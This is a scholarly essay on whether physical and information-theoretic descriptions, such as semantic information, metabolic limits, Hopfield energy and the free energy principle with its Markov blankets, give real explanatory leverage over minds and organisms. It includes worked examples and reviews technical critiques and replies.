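Their test has three steps. A researcher first chooses a measure of how well the system is maintaining itself, which they call a viability function. They use negative entropy, because an organism has to stay within a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its parts. Next, the researcher scrambles the correlations between systems and their surroundings, leaving everything else the same. The last step is to compare viability after a chosen time with what it would have been without the scrambling. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine applying the test to three kinds of things:

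| System | Scrambling | Time | Effect on viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Swap them between fields | 1 year | Hardly any |
| Hurricanes | Move them to other stretches of warm ocean | 1 hour | Hardly any |
| Birds that have hidden food | Put them in random places in the forest | 1 year | More birds die |

The hurricane, like the Great Red Spot in Walker's argument, is a dissipative structure, so neither its distance from equilibrium nor its dissipation would distinguish it from the bird. The bird differs in relying on information about where it is.

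Scrambling everything shows that some of the information mattered, but not which part. To find that part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the scrambling that destroys as much information as possible without reducing viability. Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places has food, and also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. This scrambling would preserve only one of the 1,001 bits, the location of the food. Information can also have a negative value, as it would for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it.

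Information can bring an organism far more energy than it uses to transmit that information. Sending one bit across a synapse takes about 100,000 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and the sunflower seed it leads to may contain a thousand joules. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's "thermodynamic multiplier" measures this kind of advantage as the gain in viability per bit.

The benefit of sensing can sometimes be calculated exactly, as Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Physics of Life*. Suppose a plant's seeds suit either wet years or dry ones, and a seed of the wrong type dies. If both kinds of year are equally likely and the plant has no warning, its best long-run strategy is to make half its seeds of each type. Given a cue that is right nine times out of ten, it should make nine tenths of its seeds the type the cue favours. Its long-run yearly growth factor is then about 1.445 times what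 it would be without the cue. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.368 nats, which is the mutual information between the cue and the weather.

Researchers have applied the scrambling test to simple models. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), a simulated forager uses a sensor to find food, and its expected lifetime is the measure of viability. According to Bartlett and colleagues, a little sensor noise does not affect survival, but beyond a threshold more noise shortens the forager's life. A similar threshold appears in Daisy-World, a model of a planet whose flowers regulate its temperature. Bartlett and colleagues argue that using semantic information is among the most distinctive features of life. They propose extending the test beyond simulations through experiments with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules.

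The test improves on several earlier descriptions by excluding thermostats. A thermostat with a faulty thermometer lasts as long as one that works, so its readings have no semantic value for it. But a bacterium following a food gradient has semantic information, and a biosphere may too, so the test, like self-production, does not single out creatures that think.

The result also depends on the researcher's choice of timescale and viability function. If the birds' test lasted an hour instead of a year, the location of the hidden food would hardly matter. Negative entropy is a crude measure of survival, because a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They reply that this function, unlike an economist's measure of what an agent wants, has to make sense for any physical system, and that an agent usually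 has to exist to achieve anything else.

Another difficulty is that people care about many things that don't affect their survival. A mathematician's knowledge of prime numbers would count as meaningless unless it helped keep the mathematician alive. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) keeps the scrambling test but measures how much the system's whole future changes, so an influential scholar's knowledge would count as meaningful. But this seems to lose the contrast with hurricanes, since small disturbances can also change a weather system's future.

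### Energy in models of cognition

Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer a general measure. Haueis and Colaço (2025), in *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, make the more practical proposal that researchers who model memory, attention or effort should check whether a brain has enough energy for the processes they propose. The brain makes up only about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses a fifth of its energy, and few models of cognition take this into account.

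Haueis and Colaço distinguish between using facts about metabolism to evaluate existing models, which removes some candidates, and using them to generate new ones. LMU's *Considering metabolism in cognitive models* (2025) gives an example of each. Colaço argues there that models in which memories rest on stable chemical equilibria are unrealistic, because such systems would soon succumb to "thermal death". As a starting point for new models, Colaço mentions a trade-off in axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. Thicker axons are faster but use more energy per bit.

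An inscription on a stone lasts for centuries without any supply of energy because a large energy barrier prevents the letters from rearranging themselves. The brain has few such barriers. Many of the proteins at a synapse last for days or weeks, while some memories last for decades, so something has to keep replacing the proteins while preserving the pattern. Thermodynamics therefore rules out a passive memory store in the brain only in combination with facts about these particular molecules.

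Many philosophers hold that a computation is independent of its medium, so neurons, chips or cogs could all carry out the same one. Haueis and Colaço can accept this and still argue that the medium matters, since a computation may require too much energy for neurons but not for a chip. Energy limits can thus help researchers decide which computations a brain might be running, but not which computations amount to thinking.

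### One limit and many designs

A critic can object that a constraint shared by all brains cannot explain why one kind of brain evolved rather than another. *Beyond scaling* provides evidence for this objection by showing that different animals have dealt with the same problem in different ways. In larger brains, the long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex take up a larger share of the volume. Rodents avoid the problem by staying small. Primates connect a smaller fraction of their neurons over long distances, and humans also divert energy from local processing to selected long-range communication. Birds have a different brain architecture, and whales and dolphins have reorganized theirs.

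The objection is correct about Landauer's bound and about the energy needed for communication in general. It is weaker when researchers add figures for a particular animal. The human cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute for the ion movements that produce spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Each spike uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, so the cortex can produce about 3 billion spikes a second, or one every six seconds for each of its 19 billion neurons. If active neurons fired 50 times a second, only about 0.3 per cent could be active at once. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives a much lower energy use, 23 picojoules per spike, but the share would still be only about 2.4 per cent.

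Neuroscientists find that only a small fraction of neurons are active at any moment, a pattern called sparse coding, and Karbowski considers energy the likely reason. The human cortex does not have enough energy to use a code in which half its neurons fire at once, although such a code could carry more information. The energy limit does not determine which neurons should fire for a face and which for a word.

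Some synapses give up information to save energy. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* describes neurons that keep the synaptic response weak, although more receptors on the receiving side would pass on more information. Maximising information per joule predicts this better than maximising information alone. The study that separated computation from communication in the cortex also used energy to predict how many synaptic signals a neuron needs before it fires. Its two predictions, 2,500 and 2,000, are encouragingly close, but agreement between predictions is weaker evidence than agreement with a direct count.

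Physical limits on sensing can also predict how small a cell can be and still follow a chemical gradient. A very small cell catches too few molecules to tell in which direction a chemical is more concentrated. Bartlett and colleagues report a calculated minimum radius of 0.3 to 0.4 micrometres in the Earth's oceans. The smallest known cells that swim along such gradients have a radius of about 0.4 micrometres.

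Each of these predictions requires an assumption about what evolution has economised on, and the assumption can be wrong. The axon that triggers a squid's escape can be about a millimetre thick, hundreds of times thicker than most axons in a human brain. A modeller who considered only energy per bit would expect a much thinner one, but a squid with a thin axon would react too slowly to get away.

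## What would count as explanatory leverage

A description of minds has explanatory leverage if it distinguishes minds from other systems, or if it can be used to answer what-if questions about minds that a rival description cannot. A model that considers only energy per bit is wrong about the squid's axon, but it makes a definite prediction that a measurement can contradict. Many of the disputed descriptions make no such prediction. Scientists may agree that one of these is true and still disagree about whether it explains anything, partly because they hold explanations to different standards.

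### Many conclusions from few patterns

People who regard one vocabulary for every level of life as an achievement can appeal to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. His *Explanatory Unification* (1981) argues that science explains by unifying, and *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989) develops the view in detail. On this account, scientists explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling them. Patterns unify better if they are few, yield many conclusions, and are stringent, meaning that it is hard for an argument to fit them.

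Stringency matters because without it the most economical pattern would be "A, therefore A", which derives every known fact from itself. Kitcher also rules out idle premises. In his example, a magician can "hex" any salt by muttering a spell over it, so all salt is hexable, and it is true that hexable salt dissolves in water. But chemists can derive the dissolving from the structure of salt and water, so by Kitcher's standard they should leave out hexability. A critic can say the same of the claim that a thermostat minimises free energy. The claim is true, but an engineer doesn't need it to work out how far the room's temperature will swing.

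Critics of unification point out that a surveyor can calculate a tower's height from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher replies that scientists usually explain a thing's size by how it was made and what has happened to it since, a pattern that also covers towers that cast no shadow. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* rejects this reply, arguing that unifying power cannot settle which of two things explains the other. The same problem arises for the stone lying in the open, since Friston's derivation works equally well whether the stone's core "infers" the air or the air "infers" the core.

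### Intervening on a system and opening it up

The philosopher James Woodward settles the direction of explanation by asking what would happen if someone intervened. Making the tower taller lengthens its shadow, but when the shadow lengthens towards sunset, the tower stays the same height. For Woodward, a good explanation answers such what-if questions, and it is deeper if its answers remain correct under a wider range of changes.

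Prediction alone does not provide explanatory leverage. *From Explanatory Ambition to Explanatory Power* (Harkness, 2015) repeats an example from the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan. A driver can predict from a car's heat gauge that the engine is about to overheat, but the gauge does not explain why, and pushing the needle back would not cool the engine.

For Craver and Kaplan, an explanatory model must do more than answer what-if questions correctly. Its variables must correspond to identifiable parts of a mechanism, and the relations between the variables must correspond to what those parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. A mechanistic account of the nerve impulse, by contrast, describes the cell membrane, its channels,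 the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave a role to the opening and closing of channels but did not specify the molecules responsible. Craver considers it only a "mechanism sketch", while others think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens's rule is to remove every premise that the conclusion does not need. An explanation of why a rock broke a window, for example, does not need the path of each splinter. The rule supports Friston's point that astronomers can ignore the Moon's craters, but it also means that free energy belongs in an explanation only if the conclusion does not follow without it.

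### Why a universal description is no evidence

Statisticians measure how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a box holds either a mouse or a stone, and the odds that it holds a mouse are 1 to 9. We learn that the contents can be described as minimising variational free energy. If that is true of every mouse and every stone, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 9. Then we learn that the contents moved away from a light. If 90 per cent of mice would do this, and 1 per cent of stones (perhaps because the box tilted), the likelihood ratio is 90. The odds become 10 to 1, so the probability of a mouse rises from 10 per cent to about 91 per cent.

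A description that does not fit everything can still be useless for this purpose. If it fitted 70 per cent of mice and 70 per cent of stones, the ratio would still be 1. This argument applies only to the bare statement that a description fits. A free-energy model with a particular planning horizon might fit a mouse's movements far better than a stone's, and that would be evidence, but it would be the planning horizon that distinguished the mouse from the stone.

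The same arithmetic applies to rival theories. Modellers who treated Watt's governor as an agent recovered exactly the engineers' equation for the engine's speed. Both accounts give any measurement of that speed the same probability, so no measurement of it could favour the agent account over the engineers'.

### Four tests and their controls

These standards suggest four questions to ask of any physical or statistical description of mind.

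| Test | Standard behind it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it separate minds from other systems? | Statistical evidence | "It dissipates free energy" also fits a candle |
| Does it answer what-if questions? | Intervention and mechanism | The heat gauge |
| Does it yield more conclusions from fewer assumptions than its rival? | Unification | Hexable salt |
| Does a result found at one level carry over to another? | Unification, with its demand for stringency | England's floor on heat barely limits the growth of bacterial populations, because bacteria do not die by turning back into food |

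A result carries over to a new level only if its premises hold there too, even when we use the same word at both levels. Not every description needs to pass every test. Someone who only wants to know how neurons store information can ignore whether the answer also fits a computer chip, but someone who claims to have found what is specific to minds has to consider it.

These tests would be too strict if no successful theory could pass them, so we can try them on two theories with good records.

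### A network that settles into its memories

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) proposed a model of how a group of neurons could recall a whole memory from part of it. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) present the model in a convenient form in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*. Each neuron is firing (+1) or silent (−1), and every neuron connects to every other. From time to time a neuron adds up the states of the others, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, then fires if the total is positive and falls silent if it is negative.

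To store one pattern, the modeller gives two neurons a connection of +1 if they have the same state in the pattern and −1 if they have opposite states. The network's "energy" is

E = −(sum over all pairs of connection × state × state)

so each pair that agrees with its connection lowers E by 1, and each pair that conflicts with it raises E by 1. Four neurons make six pairs.

| Neurons that differ from the stored pattern | Pairs that agree | Pairs that conflict | E |
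|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

Suppose the pattern is (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the network starts at (+1, +1, −1, +1), with the last neuron wrong. That neuron has connections of −1, −1 and +1 to the others, so its total input is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and it switches to −1. The other three neurons initially receive totals of 1, 1 and −1, which match their states. The network has recalled the pattern, and E has fallen from 0 to −6. If two neurons are wrong, the cue is equally close to the pattern and to its mirror image, in which every state is reversed. Which one the network reaches depends on which neuron updates first.

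E falls because a neuron changes state only when that state conflicts with its total input, and each change lowers E by twice the size of that input. The network has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop in one where changing any single neuron would not lower E. This "energy" has no units and is neither thermodynamic nor variational free energy, and real neurons would use ATP while it fell.

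### What the energy function explains

Hopfield's model can be used to answer many what-if questions. In his simulations of 30 neurons with five stored patterns, a cue with up to five wrong neurons led to the nearest memory more than 90 per cent of the time, while a cue with twelve wrong did so only about 20 per cent of the time. With 100 neurons, two patterns that differed in 30 places usually both remained stable, but two that differed in only 10 often merged into one.

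The model also explains why memory runs out. When connections store several patterns at once, with strengths scaled to the number of neurons, each neuron in a recalled pattern receives a signal of size 1 that keeps it in the right state. It also receives interference from the other patterns, typically of size

√(P/N)

for P random patterns in N neurons. In a network of 100 neurons, the interference is about 0.22 with five patterns and 0.37 with fourteen. Interference of 0.37 rarely overwhelms a signal of 1, but each neuron that does go wrong adds to the interference on the others, so errors can spread.

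Hopfield estimated from simulations that a network could hold about 0.15 patterns per neuron. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later calculated a limit of about 0.138, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. According to *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, the network recalls patterns up to this limit with errors of a few per cent, and refined calculations barely changed the figure. Above the limit, the network forgets nearly all of its patterns, as *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) explains. A network of 100 neurons can hold about 13 random patterns. The 0.138 limit follows from the rule for setting the connections, without any parameter being adjusted to obtain it.

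The value of E explains much less than the rule does. In an exercise from *Learning About Learning* (2026), a network stores pictures of an X and an H that have the same energy E. A graph of E shows that the network has settled but not which letter it has recalled. To find that out, a student has to compare the network's state with each stored picture.

Falling energy does not distinguish memory from other processes either, since a marble rolling into a bowl also loses energy. Hopfield adds that a useful memory needs many stable states and an easy way to make any chosen set of states stable. An egg box with a marble in it meets the first condition but not the second, because it is hard to give the box new hollows. These conditions distinguish memory from other processes but are not specific to minds, and Hopfield suggested building networks that meet them as computer chips.

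Yampolskaya and Mehta describe how biologists have carried the model from neurons to genes. A cell's gene activity takes the place of firing, and stable cell types take the place of memories. The limit of 0.138 does not carry over, because it was derived for random patterns, whereas cell types in the same organ have similar gene activity. Modellers therefore set the connections by a different rule that corrects for the overlap. Researchers can then use the model's measure of resemblance to place individual cells among known cell types. This is a stronger transfer than the use of "memory" for Levin's two-headed planarians, which so far carries over the existence of several stable states but no comparable rule for storing new ones.

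### Where the energy function fails

The proof that E always falls requires symmetric connections, meaning that any two neurons affect each other equally strongly. Two neurons show what can happen otherwise. Suppose A pushes B towards A's own state with strength +1, while B pushes A towards the opposite of B's state with strength −1. If both start out firing, A receives −1 and falls silent, then B receives −1 and falls silent. Now A receives +1 and fires, then B receives +1 and fires, returning the pair to its starting state. No quantity can fall at every step and return to its starting value, so no energy function of this kind can describe the pair. The pair also has no stable state in which to keep a memory.

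Real neurons often connect in one direction only, as Hopfield recognised. In simulations of 30 neurons with random, asymmetric connections, the network most often still reached a stable state, but sometimes it alternated between two states or wandered among a few similar ones. When Hopfield stored patterns and removed one connection from each pair, the network made more mistakes but still had stable memories. Hopfield's explanation is that asymmetry adds a random part to each change in E, which acts like thermal noise. Recall can therefore still work when the proof no longer applies, but A and B show that it does not work in every asymmetric network.

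Because the account can fail, modellers learn something about a network's connections when it succeeds. A and B spend equal time in each of their four states, so every state has the same surprisal, and a description analogous to Friston's derivation would count all their motion as circulation and none as descent. That description would still be true, but it would not show that the pair can't hold a memory.

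### Selection with its blanks filled in

Hohwy compares the free energy principle to natural selection because natural selection is also very general, far more so than Hopfield's model. Kitcher's analysis shows why natural selection can still explain things despite its generality. Darwin's simplest pattern of argument explains why nearly all members of a group have some trait. To use it, a biologist must specify the ancestral population, the environment, the variants of the trait and the average number of surviving offspring that each variant leaves. The argument also requires that offspring inherit the variants, that no new variants appear, and that enough generations pass. A biologist can find any of these premises false.

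Once numbers are filled in, the pattern yields definite predictions, which the slogan that the fittest survive does not. Suppose 1 per cent of a population of bacteria carry a variant that gives them 10 per cent more surviving offspring than the rest, and offspring always inherit it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, so carriers make up 99 per cent of the population after about 96 generations. With an advantage of 1 per cent, this takes about 924 generations. If offspring got their variant at random instead of from their parent, the advantage would have no lasting effect.

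Selection can also explain a fact that a complete causal history would leave puzzling. Kitcher imagines a city whose hospitals record about 1.04 boys for every girl over a century. Doctors could in principle trace the causes of every birth, but the detail would obscure the reason for the ratio. Kitcher argues that selection favours roughly equal numbers of boys and girls at reproductive age, and that more boys than girls die before then. If so, a boy's chance of reaching that age should be about 4 per cent lower than a girl's, which demographers can check against death records.

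Natural selection is the best precedent for people who defend general principles in biology, since its broad pattern explains more than the details do. But it succeeds because biologists have independent ways to work out the details it leaves open. Geneticists can establish how offspring inherit a trait, and ecologists can model how much each variant helps an organism survive and reproduce.

Models of perception also leave things unspecified. Gómez-Sena (2026) argues that predictive and Bayesian frameworks explain how an organism weighs expectation against evidence, but not what counts as a signal or a good outcome, or which hypotheses the organism can consider. In the rustle example, the modeller supplied both hypotheses, the fox and the wind. Gómez-Sena thinks evolutionary history has to supply them for a real rabbit, and expects the complexity of animals' emotions to depend on the range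 of things that matter to them rather than on brain size. A biologist who knew which predators a rabbit's ancestors had faced could fill in part of the model before watching the rabbit.

### What a system should do and what it does

Harkness raises a different difficulty. The concepts in free-energy models are functional, so they specify how a system should work but not how it does. "Precision", for example, is the weight a system should give a signal, given how noisy the signal is. Knowing the right weight does not tell us what sets it in a brain, or whether anything does. A system may not work as it should, as with the thermostat that switched its heater off when an agent planning ahead would have kept it on. Functional theories also apply to anything that performs the function, so Harkness warns that without biological detail "we could also be investigating Martians".

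Harkness nevertheless defends the free energy principle as a guide to finding mechanisms. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver regard a functional description as an incomplete description of a mechanism that researchers can fill in. Friston's group has proposed that the chemical messenger dopamine sets precision in the brain. If so, precision has a physical counterpart, and researchers can ask what that counterpart is made of and what larger process it serves. Harkness connects precision to attention. When two images compete for the same place in a person's view, attention helps determine which one the person sees, perhaps by raising the precision of one signal. An experimenter could alter dopamine with a drug and test whether the competition changes as this account implies.

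This reply is reasonable, and it answers the charge that functional concepts are useless. But guiding research is different from explaining something. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail suggested the ring structure of benzene, but chemists accept the ring because of experiments on benzene. Other ideas could also have guided the same research. Engineers were weighting signals by their reliability long before anyone proposed the free energy principle, and a neuroscientist who knew their methods could have looked for something similar in the brain.

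Harkness adds that the principle is not tied to any single neuroscientific theory. If dopamine turned out to have nothing to do with precision, researchers would look for another mechanism, and the principle would be unaffected. Harkness's proposal about attention would be wrong, however, so it is the part that an experiment can support.

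## Whether the mathematics holds for real organisms

Byrnes and Ramstead both take the free energy principle to be true of everything that persists, which Byrnes counts against it and Ramstead in its favour. Some mathematicians and physicists doubt that it holds so widely. The derivation goes from a steady state to a boundary, then from the boundary to beliefs, and each step may need conditions that few real systems meet.

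Some people who work on the principle have shared these doubts. Da Costa recalls realising, during a year of research with Friston, that the principle was still a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations, and spent a doctorate trying to supply them. Millidge and colleagues wrote their walkthrough to show the principle at its best, but in an appendix they called its mathematical difficulties "substantial and still under significant discussion within the community".

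### A boundary that leaks

The derivation relies on two conditions. The first is that inside and outside do not directly influence each other. The second, the blanket condition, is that they are statistically independent given the blanket's present state. An early version of the theory presented the second condition as a consequence of the first. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other.

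Suppose a fire alarm on the outer wall of a building sounds for a few seconds and stops. Passers-by look up, and people inside start walking to the exits. The two groups cannot see or hear each other. Someone who knows only that the alarm is silent now can still guess from the faces in the street that people inside are leaving, because both groups are still reacting to the ring, which the alarm's present state does not show.

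Biehl and colleagues' counterexample has one external quantity η, one sensory quantity s, one active quantity a and one internal quantity μ:

dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a
ds/dt = −⅔η − s − ⅔a
da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ
dμ/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ

Each quantity also receives random noise of the same strength. The internal state μ does not appear in the equations for η and s, and the external state η does not appear in those for a and μ. The system settles into a steady state, but in the distribution that Biehl and colleagues give for it, η and μ still have a correlation of about 0.15 when s and a are known.

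A second system adds direct links between inside and outside, with a strength of about −0.08. This value removes the remaining dependence between the two, so the system has a perfect statistical blanket even though no barrier separates them.

The step from having a boundary to having beliefs also has problems. In the early version, each internal state encodes a belief about the outside, and the internal flow makes that belief correct. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems for which no such belief exists, and others in which it exists but can be wrong by any amount. Friston's later papers instead base the belief on the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory, because the belief then depends on the blanket alone. For the stone lying in the open, the belief about the air could be worked out from the surface temperature,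 whatever the temperature of the core.

Biehl and colleagues do not conclude that the general idea is worthless. They add that their objections do not apply to any model whose author assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

### What the defenders conceded

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied that some of these observations are correct but none invalidates the principle. They also said that the 2019 monograph contains at least one technical error.

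They agree that the blanket's two kinds of separation are independent, but answer that the principle applies only where both hold, which they admit early papers did not make explicit. They then give conditions that guarantee both. The most important is that the circulating part of the flow must not couple external or sensory states to active or internal ones. Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples violate this condition, so they fall outside the theory.

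On wrong beliefs, Friston and colleagues reply that the size of the error does not matter if it is the same everywhere, because only the slope of the free energy affects the motion. Adding 100 metres to every height on a map would not change which way a ball rolls. If an observer reads the stone's core as encoding an air temperature that is always 20 degrees too high, the divergence from the correct belief is a constant 62.5 nats. By this argument, the stone's warming and cooling still counts as approximate inference, although most people would call a thermometer with the same fault broken. Friston and colleagues also accept that nothing guarantees a constant error. Their considered claim is that a system at steady state can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

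They add that the inference appears only on average, as when neuroscientists average a brain's responses to a repeated sound. In their example of a mercury thermometer, the mercury's volume counts as an active state although it has no noticeable effect on the air.

The reply removes the contradiction by narrowing the claim. How much is left depends on how many systems meet both conditions.

### Perceiving and acting

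In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium. In these systems, every quantity returns towards its average at the same rate, and the others push it weakly in proportion to their values. The researchers assumed that inside and outside do not influence each other directly, then checked the remaining requirements.

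For single quantities, the correlation that remains between inside and outside once the blanket is known is approximately

¼ (C_ηs × C_μs + C_ηa × C_μa)

Here C_ηs is the strength with which the sensory state changes the outside, C_μs the strength with which it changes the inside, and so on. Each product describes one blanket state acting on both sides, like the alarm. If all four strengths are 0.1, the correlation is 0.005, and if they are 0.2, it is 0.02. So the correlation is very small when the coupling is weak, and a defender can fairly call the boundary a blanket for practical purposes. An exact blanket requires the products to be zero or to cancel.

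The rule about circulation is much harder to meet. In these systems, the circulation between actions and the outside is proportional to C_ηa, the strength with which actions change the outside, and the circulation between the senses and the inside is proportional to C_μs, the strength with which the senses change the inside. Weak coupling therefore does not make these circulations negligible, because they are as large as the influences themselves. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing them requires that actions no longer change the outside directly and the senses no longer change the inside directly. This leaves a chain from the outside through the senses and then the actions to the inside, in which neighbours influence each other equally. Biehl and colleagues had already derived a similar chain in a different way, and doubted that anyone could still call its middle links sensory and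 active.

Influence through an animal's senses and muscles runs mainly one way, which is why they are useful. When a rabbit hears a fox, the fox's footsteps move the rabbit's eardrum, but the eardrum has almost no effect on the fox. When the rabbit kicks, its leg muscles move the soil far more than the soil moves the muscles. Aguilera and colleagues make the same point about a cell, which needs one-way exchanges with its surroundings to keep its inside different from its outside. The symmetrical chain doesn't allow such exchanges, because detailed balance can fail only within a group of states, not between groups.

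Friston and colleagues allow a wider class of systems than this chain, with circulation between the outside and the senses and between the inside and the actions. Their equations then let actions change the outside directly. But in a linear system, the strength of that influence must equal the circulation between the outside and the senses multiplied by the statistical link between senses and actions. A small change to one coupling would usually break this equality, and nobody has shown that evolution or learning maintains it.

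Aguilera and colleagues also asked whether the free energy describes what a system does when the conditions hold. It gives the average rate of change over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a particular state, and this can mislead. Take two quantities with equal noise:

dy/dt = −y + b
db/dt = −b − ½y

Both b and y spiral in to zero if left undisturbed. When b is 1, the most likely value of y is 2/11, or about 0.18. At that point y is rising at a rate of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, so the average flow points away from zero. This average is taken with b held at 1, but in the real system b is falling and soon pulls y down with it. Aguilera and colleagues describe a system of this kind and conclude that free energy can indicate the opposite of the actual behaviour. They compare this to evolution. Even if the animals in a population act, on average, to pass on as many genes as possible, a biologist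 can't predict from this what one animal will do next.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in the equations for the most likely state. But they argue that the critique misinterprets how surprisal relates to free energy, especially where each has its minimum. Neither outcome of this dispute would change the finding about one-way influences.

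The calculations cover only weakly coupled linear systems, and real nervous systems are neither weakly coupled nor linear. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger or more complicated coupling to make the problem worse, because it adds ways for inside and outside to become correlated, but they leave this to future work.

### An organism that grows

Both sides of that exchange assume a steady state. Nave argues that organisms are too unstable to have one, and growth poses the same problem more simply. In a steady state, a system enters each of its states as often as it leaves it. But a newborn baby is about 50 centimetres long, grows past that length, and never returns to it.

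Earlier versions of the principle assumed that organisms are ergodic as well as in a steady state. In an ergodic system, the share of time spent in a state, over a long enough period, equals the probability of that state. This let Friston infer that 37 °C has low surprisal from the fact that a healthy person's temperature is usually near 37 °C. But the result depends on the period. Over the 1,000 years after birth, a person who lives to 80 spends 92 per cent of the time dead, so the states of a corpse have the lowest surprisal. A theorist can avoid this by ending the period at death, but that choice assumes that a living thing stays in its usual states, and the theory was supposed to explain what keeps it there.

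Ergodicity is a strong assumption even in physics. Physicists have proved it for few systems, and a small sample of thin hydrogen gas would take far longer than the age of the universe to return close to its starting arrangement. Living things explore even less of their range of possibilities. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins with 200 amino acids, so cells have tried almost none. Which proteins an organism uses depends on its ancestry, not on any long-run average.

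Defenders reply that organisms are "locally" ergodic, because they keep returning to a limited set of states while they live. This is a good approximation for body temperature and heart rate. A child who grows six centimetres a year grows less than a fifth of a millimetre in a day, so a model of one day can ignore growth. But such a model can't explain growth, or anything else that happens once and permanently changes the child.

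A stable state in a model need not be a healthy one, either. Models of gene networks have many stable patterns of activity. Some match known cell types and some match cancer, but most match no observed cell. A cancer cell's pattern helps the tumour persist but may kill the patient. Biologists have to study the particular organism to decide which stable states count as self-maintenance. Each fact they add makes the model more realistic but means it fits fewer organisms.

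### Blankets in a model and boundaries in the world

The idea of a Markov blanket comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to simplify calculations with many variables. For example, if we know which versions of a single gene both parents carry, knowing the grandparents' versions doesn't help us predict which versions a future child will inherit. The parents are then a Markov blanket between the grandparents and the child, even though they are not a physical boundary like a membrane.

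Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle conflates two kinds of blanket. Pearl's blanket is a feature of a probability model and can change when the modeller chooses different variables, while Friston's is supposed to be a real boundary that channels all influence between a thing and its surroundings. Biehl and colleagues' second system has a perfect statistical blanket but also direct links across it, so finding Pearl's kind does not establish Friston's.

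In October 2026, Pearson tested whether an organism-like thing has a blanket where its boundary appears to be. The test used the self-replicating chemical spots whose free energy rises before they divide, simulated with the Gray–Scott model. In this model, one chemical, the food, enters everywhere, while the other makes more of itself by consuming the food and then decays. The spots are good candidates for having blankets because Friston had argued that blankets should arise wherever forces act only over short distances.

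A program drew an outline around each spot in 500 snapshots, giving about 96,000 cases. Pearson measured the inside as the average concentration of the second chemical in the spot's core, and the outside as its average concentration in a ring just beyond the outline. The proposed blanket was the net flow of each chemical across the outline. If those flows form a blanket, knowing the inside should not help predict the outside among spots with the same flows.

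The inside and outside remained related even after accounting for the flow. The correlation between them was −0.24, and taking account of the flow weakened it only to −0.19. Pearson also used mutual information, which detects relationships that a correlation misses. It rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats when the flow was known. The flow across an outline depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side, so knowing it links them. In the same way, the ages of two strangers are unrelated, but someone who learns that one is three years older than the other can work out either age from the other. Pearson then replaced the flow with the concentrations at the outline itself, which lowered the mutual information to 0.061 nats, still far from zero.

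A thicker boundary worked better. Pearson used a band of the surrounding chemicals, together with the flow, as the blanket and measured the outside just beyond it. For comparison, the program did the same for discs of equal size where there was no spot.

| Width of the band, in spot radii | Dependence for spots (nats) | Dependence for empty discs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flow only) | 0.173 | 0.217 |
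| 0.4 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.032 | about 0 |
| 1.1 | about 0 | about 0 |

So the spots do have blankets, but each blanket lies in the spot's surroundings and is as thick as the spot's radius. The empty discs also have blankets, which are thinner. Diffusing chemicals will separate any region from whatever is far enough away, whether or not the region contains anything.

The test has limits. Pearson compared averages rather than every detail of the chemicals, looked at single moments, and simulated a system without the random noise that Friston's derivation includes. Some other choice of variables might give a thin blanket, but if a theorist searches until one turns up, the blanket will depend on the search. The full theory also requires a steady-state distribution over all of the roughly two million quantities in the simulation, which nobody can check directly even in this simple world.

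### From steady states to paths

Defenders of the principle can respond by treating the blanket as a history. In the fire alarm example, someone with a complete record of when the alarm sounded learns nothing more about the people inside by watching the street. Friston and colleagues have a version of the principle that defines the blanket this way, and it avoids several of the objections.

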